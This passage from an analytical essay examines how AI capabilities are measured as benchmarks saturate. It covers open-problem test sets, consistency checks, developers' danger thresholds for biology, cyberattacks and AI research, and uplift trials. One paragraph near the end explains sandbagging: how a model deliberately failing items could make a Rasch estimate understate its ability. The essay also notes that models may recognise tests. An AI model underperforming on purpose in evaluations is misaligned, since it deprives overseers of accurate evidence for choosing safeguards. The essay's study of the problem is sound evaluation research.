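Reaching human level is therefore different from saturating a test. Akhtar and colleagues note that a benchmark can still separate models that all score above the human baseline. C-test ONE's sequences, whose difficulty is computed, also avoid the first two limits.

METR's newest tests are already limited by how well people can check the results. When models were asked to design an AI evaluation, METR's staff had to grade the results themselves. Faisal reports that a year earlier the staff would have put every model "clearly below the bar", while Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". These grades are ordinal, and they depend on the staff judging evaluations better than the models do. If a model proposed a valuable evaluation but the staff didn't recognize its value,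 they would give it a low grade.

### Harder questions from experts

The obvious remedy is to write harder items, which can separate models that score the same on an old test, as Hong's tests on Epoch AI's own work did for the two models tied at the top of the ECI. But the cost rises with the length of the tasks. GPQA cost about $100,000. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, which could easily cost more than $1 million before paying for the tasks to be written. METR's November suite contains much longer tasks, but according to Faisal, most of its human times are estimates. New suites also take time to build. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a suite that takes seven months to build needs tasks about four times as long as today's to be equally hard for the models available when it is finished.

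Partial scoring can make a test item last longer. *FrontierCS* (2025) introduced 156 open-ended problems in computer science, many of them variants of competition problems for which no fast exact method is known. A model submits a program, and an automatic scorer measures the quality of its solution. In a problem about planning delivery routes, for example, a shorter route scores higher even if nobody knows the shortest one. This approach requires problems whose solutions a program can score. In December 2025 the leading reasoning models were still far behind human experts, and giving them more time to reason didn't close the gap. They often produced code that merely worked instead of looking for a better algorithm.

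### Problems that nobody has solved

When a test made of unsolved problems is released, its answers can't be in the training data, and solving one of the problems is useful in itself. *OEIS Open* (2026) gives another reason to build such a test. AI models have proved new results, but researchers rarely give different models the same open problems, so we often don't know when models first became able to prove a result, or which current models could prove it.

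Testers still have to recognize a correct answer. Two early collections, HorizonMath with 101 problems and FrontierMath: Open Problems with 50, use problems whose answers are much easier to check than to find. For instance, a model might have to construct an object with certain properties, which a program can then verify. Most open problems in mathematics don't fit this format because they call for a general proof. Problems that do fit can also be impossible to solve, because the required object may not exist. FrontierMath: Open Problems estimates that 10 to 40 percent of its problems are unsolvable, which puts the highest possible score between 30 and 45 out of 50.

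*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) avoids the first drawback by stating each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A problem counts as solved when a program accepts the proof. OEIS Open does the same with 492 conjectures about number sequences. People no longer need to follow the proof, so their ability to check answers limits mathematics tests much less. Someone still has to check that the Lean statement matches the original conjecture, because otherwise a model could prove something easier.

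| Collection | Problems | How a submission is checked |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | 50 | A program tests the proposed answer |
| OEIS Open | 492 | A program checks a Lean proof |
| OpenFrontiers-Bench | 200 | Two programs check a Lean proof |
| OpenProblemBench | 82 | Four AI models assess the submission |

*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes theoretical physics as well as mathematics and uses AI models as graders. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, with 14.0 percent of problems judged solved, compared with 5.5 to 6.7 percent for full-size open models and 2.4 to 3.7 percent for smaller, faster ones. Out of 82 problems, that is roughly eleven or twelve for GPT-6 Astra, five for the full-size open models, and two or three for the smaller ones. These scores leave plenty of room for improvement, but they are all too far below 50 percent to tell us much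 about the models. The four graders also have no reference solutions. The benchmark reduces the risk of grading errors by using problems whose decisive claims are comparatively easy to check, but graders of similar ability to the models they grade may share their blind spots.

Answers were harder to check for UQ, a collection of unanswered questions from the Stack Exchange websites. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), ambiguous questions and unreliable automatic checks make UQ a poor measure of progress.

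An unsolved problem also works as a test only until someone publishes the solution. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) measured this effect by including recently solved problems and testing seven AI agents with different levels of access to outside information. Agents with live web access succeeded mainly by finding the published solutions, and agents without outside sources rarely rediscovered them. The agents also tended to give up on very hard problems before time ran out, so some failures may reflect a lack of persistence rather than of ability. To compare two models fairly, testers should give them the same problems at the same time. Results from different years are hard to link, because the answers to the problems they share may have become public in the meantime.

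The number of open problems a model solves is also hard to interpret as a measure of its ability. The difficulty of these problems is unknown, so a model that solves three may be more capable than one that solves six.

### Contests between AI systems

Contests between AI systems don't run out of difficulty, because stronger systems also make stronger opponents. But contests work well in chess because the rules determine who won. For legal advice or a research plan, someone has to decide which of two answers is better, so the contest is limited by that person's judgment. Even in chess, a contest measures the program as a whole. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that people can see that a program has won but can't tell which of its moves were mistakes. A user who relies on a system for one important decision needs to know how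 often its individual decisions are badly wrong, which a contest rating doesn't measure.

### Answers that contradict one another

Fluri and colleagues look for mistakes without knowing any correct answers. They ask a system questions whose answers must be logically consistent, and check whether they are. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70 percent chance of happening and a 50 percent chance of not happening. The two should add up to 100 percent, so at least one is too high by 10 points or more, although we can't tell which.

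The first program tested was Leela Chess Zero, which is far stronger than any person. It rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or mirroring a position with no pawns and no castling rights doesn't change who should win, and neither does playing the only legal move, so the ratings before and after should agree.

| Check | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.5 |
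|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

Serious contradictions were rare, but some were mistakes a beginner could recognize. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. That move allowed White to force checkmate, and once it was played, Leela put Black's chance at zero. Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Stockfish had similar failures.

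GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also answered forecasting questions. The percentages measure how often the answers contradicted each other by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 told to consider the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100 percent | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
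| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

GPT-4 was much more consistent than GPT-3.5 on the first two rules but only slightly more consistent on the third, which was the most complicated. The last column shows that a remedy for one kind of contradiction didn't help with the others. This matters because developers can train a model only on the checks they have thought of. These models are from 2023, so readers can infer little about current models from the percentages, but the method doesn't require an expert and remains useful when models surpass people.

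In another test, GPT-3.5 decided whether to release suspects on bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it refused bail to a suspect but granted it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. Lawyers may disagree about whether the suspect deserved bail in the first version, but hardly anyone could defend both decisions.

A system can, however, be consistent without being capable. A forecaster who answers "50 percent" to every question will pass all three checks in the forecasting table, and a chess program that rates every position as a draw will pass the chess checks. The results therefore can't rank systems by capability, but they can show that a system is wrong at least some of the time. Testers lose that kind of evidence when a model solves everything in their suite.

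How often researchers find such errors depends on how they search for them. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many large contradictions when they bred new chess positions from those where Leela had contradicted itself most as when they used random positions. Even if a stronger system passes a million random checks, a better search may still find a position it gets wrong.

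## What tracking dangerous capabilities requires of a scale

A developer still has to decide how to protect a model when tests no longer give a clear answer about its capabilities. Large developers have tried to prepare for this by describing the capabilities that would require stronger safeguards, mainly in biology, cyberattacks and AI research. To help them, a scale has to show whether a model has reached one of these capability thresholds and, if possible, how soon the next model will.

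### How developers word their thresholds

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was revising it last August, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability: High, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, which could open new ones.

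Many of the thresholds are about uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI system than without it.

| Field | Developer | What the model can do | What it is compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Anthropic, known weapons | "Significantly help" people with a basic technical education to make and use them | What such people could do anyway |
| Biology | Anthropic, new weapons | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier | A few hundred leading specialists, in a world with only the AI of 2023 |
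| Biology | Google | Give people with low to medium resources enough "uplift" to add severe expected harm | The same people without generative AI |
| Biology | OpenAI, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Novices with the tools of 2021 |
| Cyber | Google | Provide "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add severe expected harm | Attackers without generative AI |
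| Cyber | OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step" | The defences of the targets |
| AI research | Anthropic, replacing staff | "Fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Its own staff |
| AI research | Anthropic, speed | Cause "dramatic acceleration", meaning twice the rate of progress | Progress before AI contributed much |
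| AI research | Google, speed | Cause AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Historical rates |
| AI research | OpenAI, High | Help every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |

Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. None of the three companies states a threshold as an ECI score, a time horizon or a loss. Most of the thresholds refer to people, either as the standard a model must reach or as the users it would help.

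Several thresholds for dangerous capabilities also specify a baseline year. Suppose OpenAI compared novices who use its newest model with novices who use last year's. Each model might add too little help to cross the threshold, even if ten models in a row had together made a dangerous task easy. Using a fixed year prevents this, but testers then have to recreate that year's conditions. This gets harder as search engines put AI-written answers above their results and fewer students remember working without a chatbot.

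The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can calculate this number before training begins, and it stays the same even if the model deliberately does badly on a test. But the same amount of computation produces more capability every year. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁵ operations two years from now will achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁵ today.

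The number of operations therefore only determines which models need closer attention. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the developers of these models to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose for themselves how much risk is acceptable. But they have to choose in advance, which keeps them from relaxing the standard when a finished model exceeds it.

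### Experts on a test, novices in a laboratory

Biology has two very different kinds of evidence about these thresholds. The *Virology Capabilities Test*, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025, compares models with experts. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, many of them with images. Each question presents several statements, and test-takers must select all the correct ones and no others. Five statements allow 32 possible combinations, so a random guess would be right about 3 percent of the time.

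Virologists who answered questions in their own specialties and could use the internet averaged 22.1 percent. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent and did better than 94 percent of the experts on the questions those experts had received.

The research organization Active Site measured uplift directly in a preregistered trial that it published in 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble a workflow relevant to biological risk. The researchers randomly assigned participants to have access to either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models.

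| Result | Internet and AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole workflow | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the cell culture difference came close. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and in a later analysis of all the tasks together, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the chance of success or reduced it by about a quarter.

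So the trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence against a smaller effect that would still matter. If AI had doubled the share of people who completed the workflow, from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of finding a significant difference.

A model can beat experts on the test yet add little in the laboratory because the two studies measure different things. On the test, the model gets a well-described problem with the relevant image. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details to mention or be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Laboratory work also takes manual skill, which written advice improves only slowly. Finally, the trial measures only what the model adds beyond what people could have found online, while the test score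 includes that knowledge.

The weakest step in a chain of tasks also limits the chance of finishing. Suppose a project has five steps, and a novice has a 60 percent chance of completing each of the first four and a 10 percent chance of completing the last, which depends on manual skill. The chance of finishing is 1.3 percent. If AI raises the first four chances to 80 percent but can't help with the last, the chance of finishing rises to 4.1 percent. The novice would still almost certainly fail, but if a thousand people tried, about 41 would succeed instead of 13. A government worried about many attempts would care about that difference, even though a trial with 153 participants could not detect it.

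Beating experts is neither necessary nor sufficient for uplift. A model that does worse than every virologist might still help someone who has no virologist to ask. Expert comparisons are more relevant to Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, which concerns a well-funded team that already has trained scientists and lacks only a leading specialist. Even so, answering 322 short questions is far from the work such a specialist does.

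Trials are also slow. Active Site's results came out more than half a year after the participants finished. At 14 ECI points a year, the best models would have gained about 7 points in six months. By the time a developer gets trial results for its current model, it will usually be deciding about the next one.

### Human levels in cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sorts its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need, from beginner to expert. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 states that the best models completed about half of the apprentice-level tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete any of its expert tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience.

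By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at roughly 70 percent of the expert tasks. The institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The previous best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

With ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The number of steps completed gives a finer measure, but the steps aren't equally hard, so going from 16 to 22 may be a larger or smaller gain than going from 10 to 16. The simulated network also had nobody defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The result shows that a model can take over a weakly defended network, while OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns well-protected systems.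 An "expert" label on the tasks doesn't show whether a model has crossed that threshold.

After early results and expert judgment, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in its model Astra. *Path to Astra* explains that on 1 September 2026, after more tests, OpenAI decided that Astra had crossed the threshold, the first of its models to do so. "We can't rule it out" is a sensible rule when a test can show only the least a model can do. Testers need to know only whether they still have good evidence that the model falls short of the threshold, not how capable it is.

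### What each decision requires

To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, a developer needs a scale that ranks models correctly and has a fixed cut-off. The size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter. Suppose any model that scores above 60 on a test needs stronger safeguards. Squaring all the scores would change the gaps and move the cut-off to 3,600, but the same models would be above it.

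A safety margin requires a scale on which the distances between scores are meaningful. Google sets "alert thresholds" below the real ones, so that a model will set off an alert before a later one becomes dangerous. Suppose the real threshold were an ECI of 180, the best models gained 14 points a year, and the developer tested them every six months. A model could gain 7 points between tests, and if the measurement might be 3 points too low, the alert should be at 170. If progress doubled to 28 points a year, the alert would have to drop to 163. Google says it may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds when the pace of progress makes the margin too small.

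Anthropic's 2023 policy required a sixfold buffer in effective compute, computing power adjusted for better training methods. In 2024 it dropped the number because the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" to support confident predictions about the right buffer. A sixfold difference in computation is easy to calculate, but nobody knew how much closer it would bring a model to being able to help someone build a weapon. The change also removed a commitment that outsiders could have checked.

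### A threshold defined by speed

Thresholds for faster AI progress are claims about speed, so even deciding whether a model has crossed one requires a scale on which distances are meaningful. Anthropic counts the pace as doubled if one year brings as much progress as two normal years would. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods three times as efficient, which together amount to a ninefold increase. Two such years would bring an 81-fold increase, so a doubled pace means achieving that in one year.

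To test this, METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and examined internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, against a threshold of 2, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included.

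This is too imprecise to decide the matter, and unequal units could raise or lower the true figure enough to change the answer. The figure would be 2.09 if a point at the top of the index represented 10 percent more ability than a point lower down, and 1.71 if it represented 10 percent less. The models would rank in the same order in both cases.

Informed people therefore disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had done so by 15 July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is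 dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's public evidence from October as showing that they had.

On 10 November Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Including expected doublings makes sense because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is done. Anthropic admitted in the same filing that it had noticed an acceleration too late in the past. But the decision then depends on a forecast, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, so outsiders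 can't check how Anthropic reached its decision.

The index also can't show why progress sped up, which matters because the threshold covers only acceleration that AI plausibly caused. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls the figure very uncertain. In July Anthropic decided that the threshold doesn't cover cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of a process that keeps speeding up. For example, if progress stays at 10 points a year but would have fallen to 4 without AI, then AI has made progress 2.5 times as fast as it would have been, but the index still rises in a straight line.

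### Other properties a scale needs

Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, or forecasting when one will, requires precise measurement near that threshold. GPT-5.1, for example, has an ECI of 149.6 with an interval from 148.5 to 150.8, so this estimate would not establish whether it had crossed a threshold of 150. Adding test items improves precision most when their difficulty is close to the threshold.

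The scale also needs to extend above the threshold. Otherwise, a model just past the threshold and one far beyond it could both solve every task and get the same score, even though they could need quite different safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research have already saturated.

The anchor and the definition of the threshold must both stay fixed. Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological weapons in May 2026 and its threshold for AI research in April and July. Such changes can be justified, and the policy lists them openly. But if a model is below a threshold in June and above it in August, readers need to know whether the model or the threshold changed.

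Testers also have to allow for the better tools, extra thinking time or further training that people may give a model after the test. Google therefore tries to test models with the additions that attackers are likely to use. It warns that other people may work much harder than its own testers to bring out a dangerous ability, so misuse tests need a cautious margin. Google doesn't expect this problem when testing whether its models can speed up AI research, because nobody is likely to try harder than Google to use them that way. An undated comparison of company policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists seven companies that commit to bringing out a model's full capabilities in tests.

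A developer could also train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, or the model could do so on its own, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model's ability is 2 logits above the difficulty of every item, so it would normally solve 88 percent of them. If it deliberately fails half of the items it could solve, it scores 44 percent, and Rasch's formula, which can't distinguish unwillingness from inability, puts its ability slightly below the items' difficulty. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the risks it is still developing tests for. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that its assessment is limited because models may have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes and may recognize tests more often than it believes.

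Finally, somebody has to test whether a higher score means more danger. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* criticizes companies for typically comparing test results with capability thresholds without estimating the actual risk. The risk also depends on how many people would attempt the harm, what else they would need and how well others could defend themselves. Active Site's trial examined one part of the link between scores and danger and found it weaker than the virology test scores might suggest.

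### How the five scales compare

The ratings below apply to the scales as they exist now. "Computed difficulty" refers to C-test ONE, in which a reference model calculates the difficulty of each sequence.

| Requirement | Human baselines | Time horizon | ECI | Loss | Computed difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order | Good on the tested skill | Good for technical tasks | Good for general ability | Poor across training methods | Good for sequences |
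| Meaningful distances | Poor: ranks and pass marks | Partial: steps are uneven | Partial: depends on the assumed curve | Poor: equal falls bring unequal gains | Partial: bits count search effort |
| Precision near the threshold | Partial: needs many experts | Poor for leading models | Partial: weaker at the top | Good | Partial: few hard items |
| Room above | Poor once models pass everyone | Partial: needs longer tasks | Partial: needs harder benchmarks | Good, though the floor is unknown | Good |
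| Stable anchor | Partial: people's tools change | Partial: the tasks change | Partial: Epoch AI may reset it | Good if the text and units stay fixed | Good if the reference model stays fixed |
| Later training and tools | Partial: covers only the tested set-up | Partial: same reason | Partial: same reason | Poor: misses reinforcement learning | Partial: covers only the tested set-up |
| Gaming and sandbagging | Partial | Partial | Poor: many tests are public | Poor: developers can raise it | Partial: new items are cheap |
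| Tested link to harm | Partial: strongest with uplift trials | Partial for AI research and hacking | Poor | Poor | Poor |

Loss and computed difficulty have the firmest anchors but the weakest connection to harm. Hernández-Orallo could calculate the difficulty of a sequence because the sequence has nothing to do with laboratories, networks or people. A test of laboratory problem-solving is more relevant to biological weapons because it contains the untidy details that make its difficulty hard to calculate.

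The ECI ranks models well on general ability, but a general score can miss a change in one dangerous skill. Removing most of virology from a model's training data would make it much less useful for building a biological weapon but hardly change its ECI. Intensive training in hacking could have just as little effect on the index. The dispute over limits on loss was about a similar problem, since reinforcement learning can add large capabilities without changing the loss.

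Time horizons are more closely connected to two of the three fields. A model that can complete a week of technical work without help is more likely to speed up AI research or carry out a long attack on a network. But the connection is still loose, because METR's tasks are tidier than real research, and measurements are least certain for the leading models, the ones a developer has to judge. Kinniment and colleagues conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

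A general scale can still help decide when to test. Google uses general benchmarks, among other evidence, to judge whether a new version of a model has improved enough to need another assessment. It then uses tests of specific threats to judge whether the version is near a threshold. The general scale only has to detect a change, which an index like the ECI does fairly well, and a false alarm leads only to another round of testing.

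### Whether human ability should set the threshold

One argument for human thresholds is that some harms are rare today because few people have the expertise to cause them. Many people might want a new biological weapon, but Anthropic's policy assumes that perhaps a few hundred have the expertise to design one. If a model can replace such a specialist, the shortage of expertise no longer protects anyone. A threshold set at the specialist's level therefore marks a real change in the world, whereas an ECI of 180 marks one only if somebody shows what models at that level can do. Officials can also understand a human threshold easily, because they already control access to dangerous materials according to what people with certain training could do with them.

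Rules based on people also still apply when developers change their training methods, whereas a limit on loss can become obsolete. A threshold based on whether a model can replace a specialist would apply equally whether the model gained its skill in pretraining, through reinforcement learning or from better tools.

Critics can answer that AI may become dangerous without matching any person. Ten thousand copies of a mediocre hacker could try ten thousand companies in one night, which no human expert could do. AI research has the same problem. Suppose AI does 95 percent of the research work at a hundred times human speed and people still have to do the other 5 percent at the old speed. The work that used to take 100 days would take about 6, so it would go nearly 17 times as fast, yet the models could not replace the research staff. This is a good reason for Anthropic to have a threshold for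 speed as well as one for replacing people. (Progress in AI would not necessarily become 17 times as fast, since experiments also need computing power.)

A human threshold can also prompt caution too early. By the spring of 2025, models had outscored most virologists on a difficult test, but that summer's models gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. A developer that treated the expert score as the threshold would have been cautious while the danger was still uncertain. That mistake seems acceptable because a missed threshold could be much worse than a false alarm, but each false alarm makes it easier for a company to argue that it can ignore the next one.

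The objection about what happens above the human level is harder to answer in some fields than in others. Once a model can replace the scarce specialist in a weapons program, a better model makes less difference to the shortage of specialists. In cyberattacks, defenders use AI too. A model that matches the best human hackers might find nothing left to exploit in a system that another model has already checked, while a slightly stronger one might get in. A useful threshold for cyberattacks therefore has to refer to the defences that attackers will actually meet, as OpenAI's does. Testers also have to keep updating the protected systems they use, even though this makes results from different years harder to compare.
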